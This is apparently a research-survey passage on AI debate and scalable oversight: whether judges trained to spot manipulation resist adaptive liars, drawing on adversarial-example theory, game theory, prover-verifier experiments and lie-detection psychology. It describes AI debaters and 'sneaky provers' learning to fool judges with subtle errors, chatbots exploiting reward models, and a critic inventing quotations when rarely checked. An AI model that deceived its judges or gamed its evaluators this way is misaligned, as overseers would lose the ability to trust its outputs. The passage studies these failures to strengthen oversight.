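A course on warning signs assumes that a judge who can't work out the answer may still notice that someone is trying to mislead her. Image researchers once hoped that detectors could similarly flag manipulated images that classifiers got wrong. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) explains why they were disappointed, by proving that detecting such images reliably is nearly as hard as classifying them correctly.

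A detector in this proof either labels an image or rejects it. It is robust at distance $\varepsilon$ around an image if it labels the unaltered image correctly and, for every altered version within $\varepsilon$, either gives the correct label or rejects. Tramèr shows how to turn such a detector into a classifier that never needs to reject and resists alterations up to half as large:

1. Run the detector on the altered image. If it gives a label, use that label.
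2. If it rejects, search every image within $\varepsilon/2$ of the altered one until you find an image that the detector accepts, and use the label it gives that one.

The attacker has moved the image by at most $\varepsilon/2$, so the original is somewhere in the search area. The detector accepts the original, so the search always finds an image. Any image it finds is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the altered image and therefore within $\varepsilon$ of the original, where every label the detector gives is correct. Engineers who design error-correcting codes use the same reasoning to show that a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

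The search would take far too long to be practical, so the proof doesn't produce a usable classifier. Tramèr uses it to check whether claims about detectors are plausible. Of 14 published detectors, 12 had results that implied a classifier far better than any in existence. One detector's reported accuracy of 75% against alterations of size 2.9 implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at size 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Most of the researchers had tested their detectors only on fixed attacks.

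Tramèr's theorem concerns a detector that already labels unaltered images correctly. The equivalent in debate is a judge who reaches the right verdict whenever nobody manipulates her. The theorem doesn't cover a person who can spot a straw man but has no idea who is right, so it doesn't show that teaching judges to detect manipulation must be nearly as hard as teaching them to judge the truth.

The theorem also needs a measure of distance that suits the problem. The number of words changed is a mathematically valid distance, but a poor measure of how much an argument's meaning has changed. Honest reports about two different bridges might read "the inspectors found no fault in the rods" and "the inspectors found a fault in the rods", which differ by one word. A liar defending the second bridge can change that word and produce exactly what an honest debater would say about the first. A judge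 who sees only the text cannot accept the honest sentence and reject the identical dishonest one. At a distance of one word, she can neither detect the lie nor judge the truth, so she has neither ability for the theorem to convert into the other.

The bridge example does support the narrower claim that when a manipulation consists of a false or missing fact, a judge needs much the same knowledge to detect it as to answer the question. Levy and colleagues' result fits this claim, since their AI judge misjudged the actors when it lacked the project's records. A judge who doesn't know the subject can check style more easily than facts, but a liar can change the style and keep the same lie.

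*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) cites a proof that for some generative tasks, in which a system produces an open-ended answer, detecting an adversarial input is strictly harder than using extra computation to correct the output. A debate verdict is a choice between two answers, so it is closer to classification than to generation. Still, the proof is a reason not to assume that detection is the easy part of a judge's job.

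### How well the comparison fits debate

In a debate, $y$ is the true answer, $\theta$ is what the judge has learned, and $\delta$ is what the dishonest debater writes. The set $\Delta$ contains everything the rules allow the debater to write.

**The debater can adapt after the list is fixed.** The comparison fits well here. The course designers first minimise the judge's errors on the manipulations in their list, and the debater then maximises the errors of a judge who has stopped learning. The results for networks trained on fixed attacks suggest that such a course could help against opponents about as skilled as those in its examples, such as a debater that hasn't trained against judges. They give no reason to expect protection from a much stronger debater. Experiments on coached human liars suggest the same.

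**Nobody agrees on what belongs in $\Delta$.** Image researchers can state exactly which alterations they mean to resist. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that language models have no comparable limit. An attack on an image has to leave the picture recognisable, or the correct label would change. But a harmful answer is harmful whatever request produced it, so researchers have no natural reason to exclude any request. Debate has the same problem, because nothing the debaters write changes whether the rod is cracked.

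This probably makes a judge's position worse than a classifier's. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a benchmark that tested 16 defended image models on nine types of attack at 20 strengths. When only the worst result across attacks counted, accuracy was below random guessing. If defences fail this badly outside the $\Delta$ they were trained on, a list of four or ten rhetorical techniques is unlikely to cover everything a debater might try.

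Attackers also face a harder search. Rando and colleagues note that gradient methods work poorly on text because it changes by whole words rather than in tiny steps, and that people were still finding better attacks than automated methods. This is less reassuring for debate, where reinforcement learning needs only the judge's verdicts to train a debater.

People who run debates can also make $\Delta$ smaller by changing the rules, whereas image researchers cannot impose rules on a real attacker. Liu and colleagues did not let debaters invent evidence. Software that checks every quotation would rule out false ones however a debater phrased them, so judges would not have to learn to recognise them.

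**People cannot train for millions of steps.** Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network on a new seven-step attack each time an image came up. A human judge might take a few-hour course and perhaps a refresher, so her training will always be closer to the fixed-attack method. Developers can retrain an AI judge as the debaters improve, which brings debate closer to the min-max method.

More training may not help a weak judge. When Mądry and colleagues trained their smallest networks against the multi-step attack, the networks gave every image the same label, even though they could learn to classify unaltered images. Similarly, a judge who practised only on manipulations too subtle for her to detect might end up distrusting everyone, although nobody has tested this.

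People have one advantage over a network whose training is finished, because they can investigate after they see the argument. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) prove that, for some generative tasks and under cryptographic assumptions, a defender who does extra computation after seeing the attack can succeed where every fixed model with the same training budget fails. A councillor who telephones the inspectors to ask about the rods is doing something similar.

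Their result for classification is less encouraging. They prove that every learnable classification task has either a defence that withstands every attacker with less than roughly the square root of the defender's computing resources, or a single attack that fools every defender with less than roughly the square root of the attacker's, or both. If such an attack existed for some kind of debate question, no course could protect a judge that much weaker than the debaters. But Gluch and colleagues model only an attacker and a defender, with nobody on the defender's side to explain what the attacker has done.

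The strongest reason to doubt that debate must repeat the history of image classifiers is that debate includes an honest opponent, while nobody points out the altered pixels to a classifier. Irving and colleagues' digit experiment comes close to giving a frozen classifier this kind of help, and the honest debater usually won. Brown-Cohen and Kenton's critic also made it harder for the solver to fool their frozen judge.

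The judges in both experiments had learned no warning signs, so the results support having an opponent but are not evidence for or against teaching judges to spot them. An opponent helps only if it can find the flaw, which obfuscated arguments prevent, and the judge can follow its explanation.

**An accusation works like a false alarm.** A detector raises a false alarm when it flags a natural image as altered, and Tramèr counts this as an error. One CIFAR-10 detector in his survey was part of a system that was 95% accurate on unaltered images, but the detector missed up to 19% of attacks and wrongly flagged up to 20% of natural images. If the three kinds of error never overlap, the system could get as few as 56% of cases right.

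Tramèr's definition does not count rejecting an *altered* image as an error, because in his setting rejection keeps the attacker from getting a wrong label accepted. In debate, the alteration could be a false accusation that the dishonest debater adds to an exchange where the honest side has argued well. If the judge then rejects the honest argument as manipulative, she has done what the accuser wanted, but the definition still counts this as a successful defence.

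Closing the gap would require the judge to reach the right verdict whatever the accuser adds. This is robust classification at the full distance $\varepsilon$, without the factor of two that made detection look easier. If the councillor throws out every argument that someone has called manipulative, the dishonest debater can win without a convincing case for keeping the bridge open, simply by calling the case for closing it manipulative.

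## Does it help to keep training the judge as debaters adapt?

Debaters can keep adapting after a judge's course on warning signs ends, so the obvious remedy is to keep training her. Image classifiers resisted attacks best when engineers recalculated the attacks throughout training, and a judge might also be harder to fool if she kept seeing the debaters' latest tricks.

The evidence is again indirect, because the judges retrained in the experiments below were AI models rather than people, and they learned from correct answers rather than from a list of warning signs.

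### What the loop needs

The training loop has four steps:

1. The debaters train against the current judge until they win more often.
2. The judge rules on a batch of their new debates, all about questions whose answers the experimenters already know.
3. The experimenters give her the right answers, and she learns from her mistakes.
4. The debaters start training against the corrected judge.

The judge has to be retrained on questions with known answers, because otherwise nobody can tell which of her verdicts were mistakes. But debate is meant for questions people can't check, so her training doesn't cover the kind of question she is needed for. *my personal research agenda version 1*, a 2026 post on AI alignment, accepts this limit and warns that it might cause instability or new kinds of failure. A debater that could tell the two kinds of question apart could also save its best tricks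 for the ones people can't check.

Repeatedly retraining the judge as debaters adapt is much harder with people than with AI judges. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) repeatedly retrained a small AI judge, starting each time from the same untrained copy. Human judges can't be reset this way because they can't forget earlier training on request.

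Human judges are also slow. To evaluate their finished models, Kirchner and colleagues collected 15,983 verdicts from 75 people. Each person had 45 seconds per verdict and worked at most four hours to avoid fatigue. That is up to 200 hours of judging for evaluation alone. Barnes and colleagues' judges spent about an hour on each debate, and at that rate the same number of verdicts would take one person about eight years of full-time work.

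In practice, developers would probably retrain a model that imitates human judges and refresh it now and then with new human verdicts.

### A game with two techniques

A small game shows what retraining could achieve. Suppose a dishonest debater has two techniques: overwhelming the judge with jargon (A) and leaving out an awkward fact (B). The judge can watch for only one in any debate. The table gives the dishonest debater's chance of winning.

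| | Judge watches for A | Judge watches for B |
|---|---|---|
| Liar uses A | 30% | 80% |
| Liar uses B | 70% | 40% |

If a course teaches the judge to watch for tactic A, and a tester then shows her only arguments that use A, the lying debater wins 30% of the time and the course looks like a success. Once the lying debater trains against her, it switches to tactic B and wins 70% of the time.

She can do better by varying what she watches for. If she watches for A in a share $p$ of debates, the liar's chance of winning is

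$$\text{with A: } 0.3p + 0.8(1-p) = 0.8 - 0.5p$$

$$\text{with B: } 0.7p + 0.4(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.3p$$

The liar will use whichever technique wins more often. Raising $p$ makes A less successful and B more successful, so the judge does best when both win equally often. That happens at $p = 0.5$, where the liar wins 55% of the time with either technique.

The liar has to vary its technique too, because a judge who knew its habits could exploit them. If it uses A in a share $q$ of debates, it wins $0.7 - 0.4q$ of them when she watches for A and $0.4 + 0.4q$ when she watches for B. The two rates are equal at $q = 0.375$, so the liar uses A in only 37.5% of debates, even though A is its best technique against a judge who isn't watching for it. It again wins 55%, and neither player can now gain by changing strategy alone, so this is the game's equilibrium.

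When every argument uses A, the judge who watches only for A loses 30% of the time, and the judge who divides her attention loses 55%. But against a liar who adapts, the first judge loses 70% of the time and the second still loses 55%. A fixed test that used only A would therefore rank the wrong judge higher.

The liar still wins more than half of these debates, and more retraining won't help the judge while the numbers in the table stay the same. If the judge could watch for both techniques at once, the liar would win only 40% of them. An honest opponent who pointed out the missing fact would also help.

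### Why retraining can go round in circles

The loop doesn't necessarily reach that equilibrium. Suppose the experimenters retrain the judge each time on only the liar's latest debates. She starts out watching for A, so the liar moves to B and wins 70% of debates. They retrain her to watch for B, and its win rate drops to 40%. The liar goes back to A and wins 80%. They retrain her to watch for A, its win rate drops to 30%, and the cycle can begin again.

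Each retraining cuts the liar's win rate by 30 or 50 points. But whenever the experimenters stop, the judge is watching for only one technique, and the liar can get around the judge by switching to another.

Smaller corrections don't solve this by themselves. The liar's overall chance of winning is

$$V = 0.4 + 0.3p + 0.4q - 0.8pq$$

The liar gains by using A more whenever $p$ is below 0.5, and the judge gains by watching for A more whenever $q$ is above 0.375. If the liar uses A too much, the judge watches for it more until $p$ passes 0.5 and the liar shifts toward B. Once $q$ falls below 0.375, the judge shifts toward watching for B. The players circle the equilibrium without getting closer if they both move in tiny steps, and drift away from it if they take larger steps at the same time.

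Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, had to deal with this when they trained an AI judge of mathematical reasoning. A generator took correct steps from worked solutions and put errors into them, while the judge learned to spot the errors. To keep the two from cycling, Juneja and colleagues penalised each for straying far from its starting point. They also changed how each one learned. An ordinary update follows the current gradient $F_t$, but theirs followed

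$$2F_t - F_{t-1} = F_t + (F_t - F_{t-1})$$

The added term is the change since the last step, so each player allows for how its opponent is changing. The researchers prove that this reaches an equilibrium in an idealised version of the game, but they don't claim that their networks reached one. With the judge's help, other models scored on average 3.4 percentage points higher on mathematics problems than with the best rival method, and 5.3 points higher on problems unlike those in training.

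A simpler precaution is to keep training the judge against old opponents as well as new ones. In that experiment, half of the judge's training examples were errors from current and past versions of the generator, so that the judge wouldn't forget how to catch the older errors. In the two-technique game, if each player responds to the other's whole history instead of the latest move, their average play always approaches the equilibrium.

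*my personal research agenda version 1* describes a test of training against past opponents, using small neural networks that played tic-tac-toe. Networks that trained only against each other's latest version were unstable and played worst. Training against the average of four past versions made progress smoother, apart from sudden collapses. Training against whichever of the four was hardest to beat gave the best and steadiest results. Tic-tac-toe has no judge, so these results are evidence about adversaries in general rather than about judges and debaters in particular.

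Evidence from chatbots supports the same conclusion. Developers often train a chatbot against a reward model, an AI judge that scores its answers, and then retrain the reward model once the chatbot has learned to exploit it. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports an experiment that repeated this cycle four times with small models, using a larger model in place of human raters. Retraining the reward model on answers from every round worked far better than retraining it on only the latest answers.

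The reward model became harder to exploit, but most of the benefit came in the first three rounds, and some exploitation remained after the fourth. Chatbots that continued from their previous version often kept bad habits they had picked up early, even though the judge had improved. Starting again from the original chatbot was safer, so anyone who corrects a judge may need to restart the debaters too.

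Kenton, Brown-Cohen and their colleagues at Google DeepMind saw no clear cycling between their solver and critic, but they kept the judge frozen, so it could not be part of any cycle. They think debate is more likely than repeated reward model updates to keep working as models improve.

### A judge that learned alongside the debaters

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes an experiment in which Anthropic tried the loop with versions of Claude 2, a model several generations behind today's. Each question was about a long passage of text and had one right answer and one tempting wrong one. Only the debaters could read the passage.

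One model wrote an argument for each answer without seeing the other argument. Software checked every quotation against the passage, and the judge was told to trust only the verified ones. While the model learned to write arguments that swayed the judge, the judge learned to predict the right answer from the arguments, using 1,586 questions with known answers. The researchers then tested the judge on 500 other questions.

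| | Step 0 | Step 25 | Step 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge who read the arguments | 73.1% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| Judge who saw only the question and answers | 67.2% | 66.0% | 67.0% |

The second judge trained on the same questions but did not improve, so the first judge had learned something about arguments, not just which answers tend to be right. The first judge's lead grew from about 6 points to about 11.

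The gain is small for a test of 500 questions, where chance in which questions were selected could easily move a score by two points. Later researchers also disagree about the result. Kirchner and colleagues cite it as evidence that training made judges more accurate, while Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, write that it failed to show a significant increase.

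Those figures come from debates between equally strong debaters. When one debater was stronger, the judge's accuracy fell sharply. The judge from step 50 did noticeably better than the earlier ones, but its accuracy still fell considerably. A dishonest debater with a lot of practice may face an honest one with little, and a better judge makes up for only part of that difference.

Debate training can help even when the judge doesn't keep learning. Arnesen and colleagues used similar questions but trained their judge once, on people's verdicts from earlier experiments, and then froze it. As the debaters learned to win, the judge's accuracy rose by 4 points. When a single model argued without an opponent, more training at persuasion brought no such improvement.

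### Judges trained on the evidence debaters choose

Irving and colleagues trained the judge in their digit experiment on randomly chosen pixels, but the debaters did not choose pixels at random. In 2026, researchers rebuilt the experiment to test how training the judge on pixels chosen by debaters would change the results.

The judge saw only four of the 36 cells in each image. An agent that could see the whole image said what was in it and picked cells to support its claim. In debates, the agent picked two of the four cells, and an opponent picked the other two to undermine the claim. Without an opponent, the agent picked all four. The images were digits, clothes and small photographs, each in an original version and a version processed to remove the easiest clues.

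They began with a frozen judge trained on random cells and varied how hard the agents tried to sway it, from picking cells at random to searching every possibility for the best choice. As a lone agent tried harder, its claims were true less often on all six sets of images, by 3.1 to 22.8 percentage points. With an opponent, the change in the agent's accuracy ranged from a 4.0-point drop to a 1.8-point gain.

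This supports having an opponent, though perhaps not for the reason debate's inventors had in mind. Averaging the frozen judge's verdicts over all possible sets of four cells, without any agents, was nearly as accurate as debate, which led by at most 2.9 points. The researchers conclude that the opponent mainly kept the agent away from the rare sets of cells that fool the judge.

They then trained judges on the cells that agents picked against them. For two of the six sets, the table shows how often the agent's claim was true.

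| Images | Judge | Agent alone | Agent with an opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Frozen | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| Digits | Trained on agents' choices | 94.4% | 93.4% |
| Clothes, processed | Frozen | 50.6% | 73.3% |
| Clothes, processed | Trained on agents' choices | 75.5% | 75.4% |

On the processed clothes, training the judge helped about as much as adding an opponent, and doing both helped little more than either alone. With a trained judge, no form of debate clearly beat a lone agent. However, the results for frozen and trained judges are not strictly comparable. Agents facing a trained judge were weaker attackers because they searched at most 1,296 of the 58,905 possible sets of cells. The trained judges in the table also saw the agent's claim, unlike the frozen ones.

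The trained judges mostly learned to accept the claim unless the cells contradicted it, which was enough to make lying risky. They did not learn anything like a list of warning signs. Other judges, which could not see the claim, benefited from information about who had picked each cell. On the digits, one such judge was right 92.3% of the time, compared with 87.0% for a judge trained without that information.

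Retraining failed in one version, where the researchers trained the judges to say only whether the agent's claim was right, instead of what was in the image. For ten of the thirteen judges, the share of true claims fell to about 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes, even though the judges' training scores kept improving. A likely reason is that once most claims are false, a judge can do well by rejecting them all, and then the agent gains nothing by telling the truth. Retraining can therefore make judges suspicious of every claim, as a badly designed course on warning signs might.

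### Why that loop did not cycle

The researchers had no trouble with cycling, because only the judge was learning. The agents were search programs with nothing to train. At every step they worked out their best choices against the current judge from scratch. If $\phi$ stands for the numbers inside the judge $J_\phi$, and $s_\phi(x)$ for the cells that agents would pick from image $x$ against that judge, training reduces

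$$L(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\text{loss}\big(J_\phi(s_\phi(x)),\, y\big)\right]$$

This quantity depends only on the judge, so a judge that keeps lowering it through training can't return to where it started.

The two-technique game works the same way if the liar adapts instantly. The liar wins the larger of $0.8 - 0.5p$ and $0.4 + 0.3p$, which forms a V when plotted against $p$, with its lowest point at $p = 0.5$. A judge who adjusts in small steps will settle close to that point.

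The argument isn't guaranteed to hold for the image judges, because a small change in the judge can make the agents abruptly switch to different cells, and the loss can jump when they do. In practice, the researchers saw no instability.

The image experiment is harder to copy with language models because nobody can search every possible argument for the best one. The debaters have to learn as well as the judge, which brings back the risk of cycling. An experimenter can get closer to the image experiment by training the debaters for a long time between small corrections to the judge, but that takes a lot of compute.

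### Provers and verifiers

Kirchner and colleagues ran the loop at OpenAI, using models from the GPT-4 family and school mathematics problems with known answers. Their judge, the verifier, read one solution at a time and scored how likely it was to be correct. A larger model, the prover, wrote the solutions. It earned rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its helpful role and wrong ones in its sneaky role. Unlike in a debate, no opponent pointed out the errors.

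Each round started with a fresh verifier, trained on a mixture of solutions from the original prover and every version since. The prover then trained against that verifier. As the rounds went on, the sneaky prover needed more training to find wrong solutions that convinced the verifier.

The results depended on the verifier's size relative to the prover's. After the first round, a verifier trained with a hundredth of the prover's computing power was hard to fool, and no attacker managed it within 8,000 steps. With a thousandth, some attackers could still fool the verifier until about the fourth round. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the prover's solutions degenerated. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust either, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes too easily. The researchers add that better settings might have made the smallest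 and largest verifiers work.

Continuing to train the judge as debaters adapt also trains the dishonest debater. The sneaky prover's early solutions were full of obvious errors, but its later ones were sound except for one small mistake, such as turning a sentence into the wrong equation. In a pilot test, people became worse at spotting the errors as the rounds went on, although the test had design flaws. People did get better at judging the helpful prover's solutions. A developer who trains an AI judge this way and then has the same debaters argue before people may be exposing those people to a much better liar.

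The helpful prover also solved fewer problems, about 60% compared with about 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided most of this loss by having one model solve the problems and training a second to rewrite its solutions so the verifier could check them. The rewritten solutions were correct 56.9% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the originals and 22.3% for their version of the older method. The sneaky model again took longer to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

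### Does the judge learn to judge, or learn its opponents?

A retrained judge may only be learning the habits of its latest opponents. If this year's liars favour short sentences, the judge can raise its score by distrusting short sentences, but that will stop working when next year's liars write long ones.

Kirchner and colleagues found signs of this in their experiment. The helpful prover's solutions were mostly correct and the sneaky prover's were mostly wrong, so a verifier could often get the verdict right by recognising which prover had written a solution, without checking the mathematics. They trained a very small model to tell the two provers' solutions apart, and by the end of the first round it could do so almost perfectly, probably from surface features such as format. A verifier that relies on such features has in effect learned a list of bad warning signs.

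In the main experiment, the difference faded, and by the last round the small model could do little better than guess which prover had written a solution. This was partly because the reward penalised any solution the verifier found less convincing than average, whether it was right or wrong. The sneaky prover therefore had to sound like the helpful one before it could be rewarded for an error. Once they sounded alike, the verifier had to judge solutions by their content.

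Under a different reward, which prioritised being wrong over being convincing, the sneaky prover kept a recognisable style throughout, and the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool. The researchers suspect that the style caused this, but they did not test it separately.

Whether retraining teaches a judge anything lasting may therefore depend on how well the liars imitate honest debaters. If they do it clumsily, the judge just learns to recognise the clumsiness. A liar that has dropped every warning sign could be useful in training, even though it is dangerous in a real debate, because a judge who is told the right answer afterwards can learn only from the substance of the arguments.

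Some of what the verifiers learned carried over to new opponents. Kirchner and colleagues trained separate attackers that shared nothing with the helpful prover during training, some with different rewards, and these also needed longer to fool later verifiers. But the attackers came from the same family of models and worked on the same kind of problem, and the researchers call their tests "far from complete". They also trained verifiers under another scheme, against provers rewarded only for being convincing. The robustness of these verifiers to new kinds of attacker increased in some cases but not in others.

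The Anthropic experiment leaves the question open because its judge faced the same kind of debater in testing as in training. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* proposes a harder test, in which researchers train the judge on several tasks, freeze it, and then train new debaters against it on a task it has never seen. If the judge has learned only the habits of its earlier opponents, the new debaters should soon learn to exploit it.

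A judge who has learned the right lesson from every past opponent can still meet a new trick. Suppose the liar in the two-technique game discovers a technique C that wins 75% of the time whether the judge is watching for A or B. Balancing her attention between A and B no longer protects the judge, because the liar will use C in every debate. If training is still running, C will turn up on questions with known answers, and the experimenters can teach the judge to watch for it. If training has stopped, or if the liar uses C only on questions nobody can check, the judge will keep losing three debates in four without finding out.

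## Which signs stay useful once debaters know them?

Even repeated retraining teaches a judge only about tricks that turn up on questions with known answers. She would be safer with signs that keep working even when the dishonest debater knows exactly what she is looking for. Economists have a theory of such signs, and psychologists have tested one by telling liars about it in advance. Researchers have also recently tested whether AI judges check what debaters tell them, though those judges had not learned a list of warning signs.

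### Signs that cost a liar more

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence asked how employers can learn anything from a qualification when every applicant knows employers want it. Suppose some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2, and the employer cannot tell them apart. A course of length $y$ costs a less productive worker $y$ in money and effort, but a more productive worker only $y/2$. The employer pays 2 to anyone who has completed a course of length $y^*$ and 1 to everyone else.

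Taking the course therefore brings a raise of 1. The less productive workers won't enrol if $y^* > 1$, and the more productive ones will if $y^*/2 < 1$. Any $y^*$ between 1 and 2 separates the two groups, even if the course teaches nothing and everybody knows the rule.

The same reasoning works for a sign of honesty in a debate. Let $W$ be the value of winning and $g$ the amount by which showing the sign raises a debater's chance of winning. If showing it costs the honest debater $c_H$ and the dishonest debater $c_D$, the sign survives disclosure when

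$$c_H < gW < c_D$$

If the sign settles the debate by itself, $g$ is 1. The honest debater must then be able to give up what the sign requires, and the dishonest debater must have to give up more than winning is worth. To show the sign, an AI debater might have to use words it could have used for something else, accept a training penalty for changing its style, or take a greater risk of losing.

A plain style fails this test. In the earlier jargon example, the liar won 10% of its debates with jargon and 60% without, so $g$ is 0.5. The liar loses almost nothing by dropping the jargon, while an honest debater may need forty words to replace one technical term. The judge cannot fix this by giving style more or less weight, because $gW$ cannot be above $c_H$ and below $c_D$ when $c_D$ is smaller.

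A quotation from a document that the judge can look up remains more useful. The honest debater only has to copy it out, while a liar whose case has no support in the documents has to invent a quotation and hope that nobody checks it.

Suppose the liar wins 30% of debates without a quotation and 60% with an invented one that nobody checks, and always loses if the judge catches the invention. If the judge checks a share $q$ of quotations, inventing one wins $0.6(1-q)$ of debates, which is less than 30% once $q$ is above one half. If the developers also penalize a debater caught inventing a quotation by the value of a whole win, the liar's expected payoff is $0.6(1-q) - q$. Checking about 19% of quotations is then enough, and software can check all of them.

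This protects the judge from invented evidence but not from real evidence that misleads. The dishonest debater in the footbridge example could quote the May inspection report word for word. But the debater has no document showing that anyone inspected the rods, so the judge learns most by asking for evidence that someone did.

### Liars who know that someone may check

The verifiability approach, a lie-detection method for interviews, relies on a sign of this kind. *Digging Further Into the Speech of Liars* describes the dilemma behind it. Liars want to give plenty of detail because it sounds truthful, but an investigator might check a detail and expose the lie. They can avoid this by giving details that nobody can check. For example, a man might say that a rabbit startled him in the park and made him drop his last cigarette, a vivid detail that an investigator can't check.

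A detail counts as checkable if an identifiable person took part in the activity or saw it, or if the activity left a record such as camera footage or a card payment. In *Exploiting Liars' Verbal Strategies by Examining the Verifiability of Details* (Nahari, Vrij and Fisher, 2014), 38 people wrote true or false accounts of a recent half hour. The liars gave fewer checkable details than the truth tellers and about as many uncheckable ones.

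Nahari, Vrij and Fisher (2014), in *The verifiability approach*, tested whether the method still works when people know about it. They collected statements from 44 people who had committed a mock crime and 43 who had not, and told half of them beforehand that an investigator would look for checkable details. The warning led truth tellers, but not liars, to add such details, which widened the gap between the two groups. By contrast, when psychologists had coached liars in the criteria of CBCA, the liars tended to catch up with the truth tellers.

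A replication by other researchers found a much smaller gap. Verschuere, Schutte and colleagues (2021), in *The verifiability approach to deception detection*, repeated the warned half of the experiment with 72 people in Amsterdam. The liars took an exam from a mailbox and copied it, while the truth tellers spent 15 minutes on ordinary business around campus. Everyone then wrote a statement to convince an interviewer of their innocence, for a chance to win €35.

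Truth tellers gave significantly more checkable details, but the difference was 0.50 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.98), compared with 1.14 in the original. With a difference of that size, a random true statement has about a 64% chance of containing more checkable details than a random false one. The truth tellers had half as much time as those in the original to do things worth reporting, which may explain part of the drop. Fewer than half of participants thought anyone was likely to check their details. Because everyone received the warning, the replication can't show whether the warning itself helped.

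A simple count of all details, checkable or not, separated the groups better, with a difference of 0.80. *How researchers can make verbal lie detection more attractive for practitioners* argues against using this count, partly because someone has to transcribe the interview first. Debates that are already in writing don't have this problem. But an AI system can easily invent uncheckable details until it reaches the word limit, so a count of all details would probably stop working as soon as debaters trained against it.

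In one experiment, warning students that their accounts would be judged on checkable details removed the gap between honest and invented accounts. In *The Verifiability Approach to Detect Malingering of Physical Symptoms*, Boskovic, Bogaard and colleagues asked students to describe a day with a real or invented complaint, such as a headache or back pain. Without a warning, checkable details made up 5% of the honest accounts and 1% of the invented ones. In a second study, 105 students first read that medical professionals would judge their accounts by how checkable the details were. The shares rose to 12% in the honest accounts and 13% in the invented ones.

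Of the 67 students who invented a complaint, 19 admitted making up checkable details and another 17 said they might have. Many named a parent, partner or flatmate who could confirm the story. The lie carried little risk because nobody else can see a headache, so a flatmate who noticed nothing wouldn't disprove it.

In *Fading Lies*, Jupe, Vrij and colleagues interviewed 142 people about a theft and gave the liars a week to prepare. Before the interviews, they told some participants how the method worked and warned others that the interviewer might also ask follow-up questions. Liars gave more details involving witnesses than truth tellers did, but truth tellers still gave more details involving digital records, such as card payments and security cameras. A liar can more easily claim that a friend was there than produce a record of a payment that never happened. Neither warning significantly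 widened the gap in checkable details between truth tellers and liars.

*Detecting Malingered COVID‐19 Symptoms Using the Verifiability Approach* (Ribatti, Lanciano and Curci, 2026) reports the most favourable recent result. The study asked 410 people to write to their doctor about a real or invented COVID-19 infection. A warning raised the number of checkable details in honest emails from 4.66 to 10.96, while the number in invented emails stayed at about 2.3. Invented emails also grew after the warning, from about 9 details to 15, but on average they gained no checkable ones. An infection comes with test dates, prescriptions and contacts, so honest writers had more checkable details to offer than someone describing a headache would. However, participants had no reward for being believed, and nobody checked what they wrote.

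The table shows the average number of checkable details people gave after a warning. The first row comes from the original data, which Verschuere and colleagues reanalysed.

| Experiment | What people lied about | Truth tellers | Liars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nahari and colleagues | A mock crime | 17.86 | 7.04 |
| Verschuere and colleagues | Stealing an exam | 7.18 | 3.76 |
| Boskovic and colleagues | A minor illness | 8.26 | 6.66 |
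| Ribatti and colleagues | A COVID-19 infection | 10.96 | 2.32 |

Truth tellers give more checkable details than liars, by an average of 0.42 standard deviations in one meta-analysis and 0.49 in another. *Verbal Lie Detection* reports that the difference grows when interviewers ask for such details. But one of the meta-analyses found a smaller difference in experiments that gave people an incentive to appear credible. This sign may therefore be less useful in debate, where training consists almost entirely of rewarding debaters for appearing credible.

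A human liar who hears a warning has to guess whether anyone will check, but a debater in training can learn this from its rewards, which depend on how often its inventions get caught over thousands of debates. Brown-Cohen and Kenton's critic made up quotations when it faced a judge that rarely caught them. For a warning to deter debaters, developers therefore have to carry it out often enough that lying lowers a debater's reward on average.

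### Judges who check and judges who summarise

A checkable claim is useful only if the judge checks it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) compared AI judges that checked claims with judges that mostly didn't. One model, the proposer, answered a question. A copy of that model, the critic, read the answer and said whether it agreed. Both then gave two rounds of speeches, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. For comparison, the researchers also ran consultancy, in which the proposer defends its answer without a critic.

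The questions were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test in which the solver works out a rule from examples of coloured grids. In an update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) added more than 700 competition mathematics problems. The judge could see the whole question and the proposed answer, so it could in principle check everything itself.

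The table shows the judges' macro-F1 scores, which average how well a judge handles correct answers and how well it handles incorrect ones. If a proposer were right 61% of the time, a judge that accepted every answer would have an accuracy of 61% but a macro-F1 of only 0.38.

| Task | Debaters and judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Answer and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
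| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
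| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

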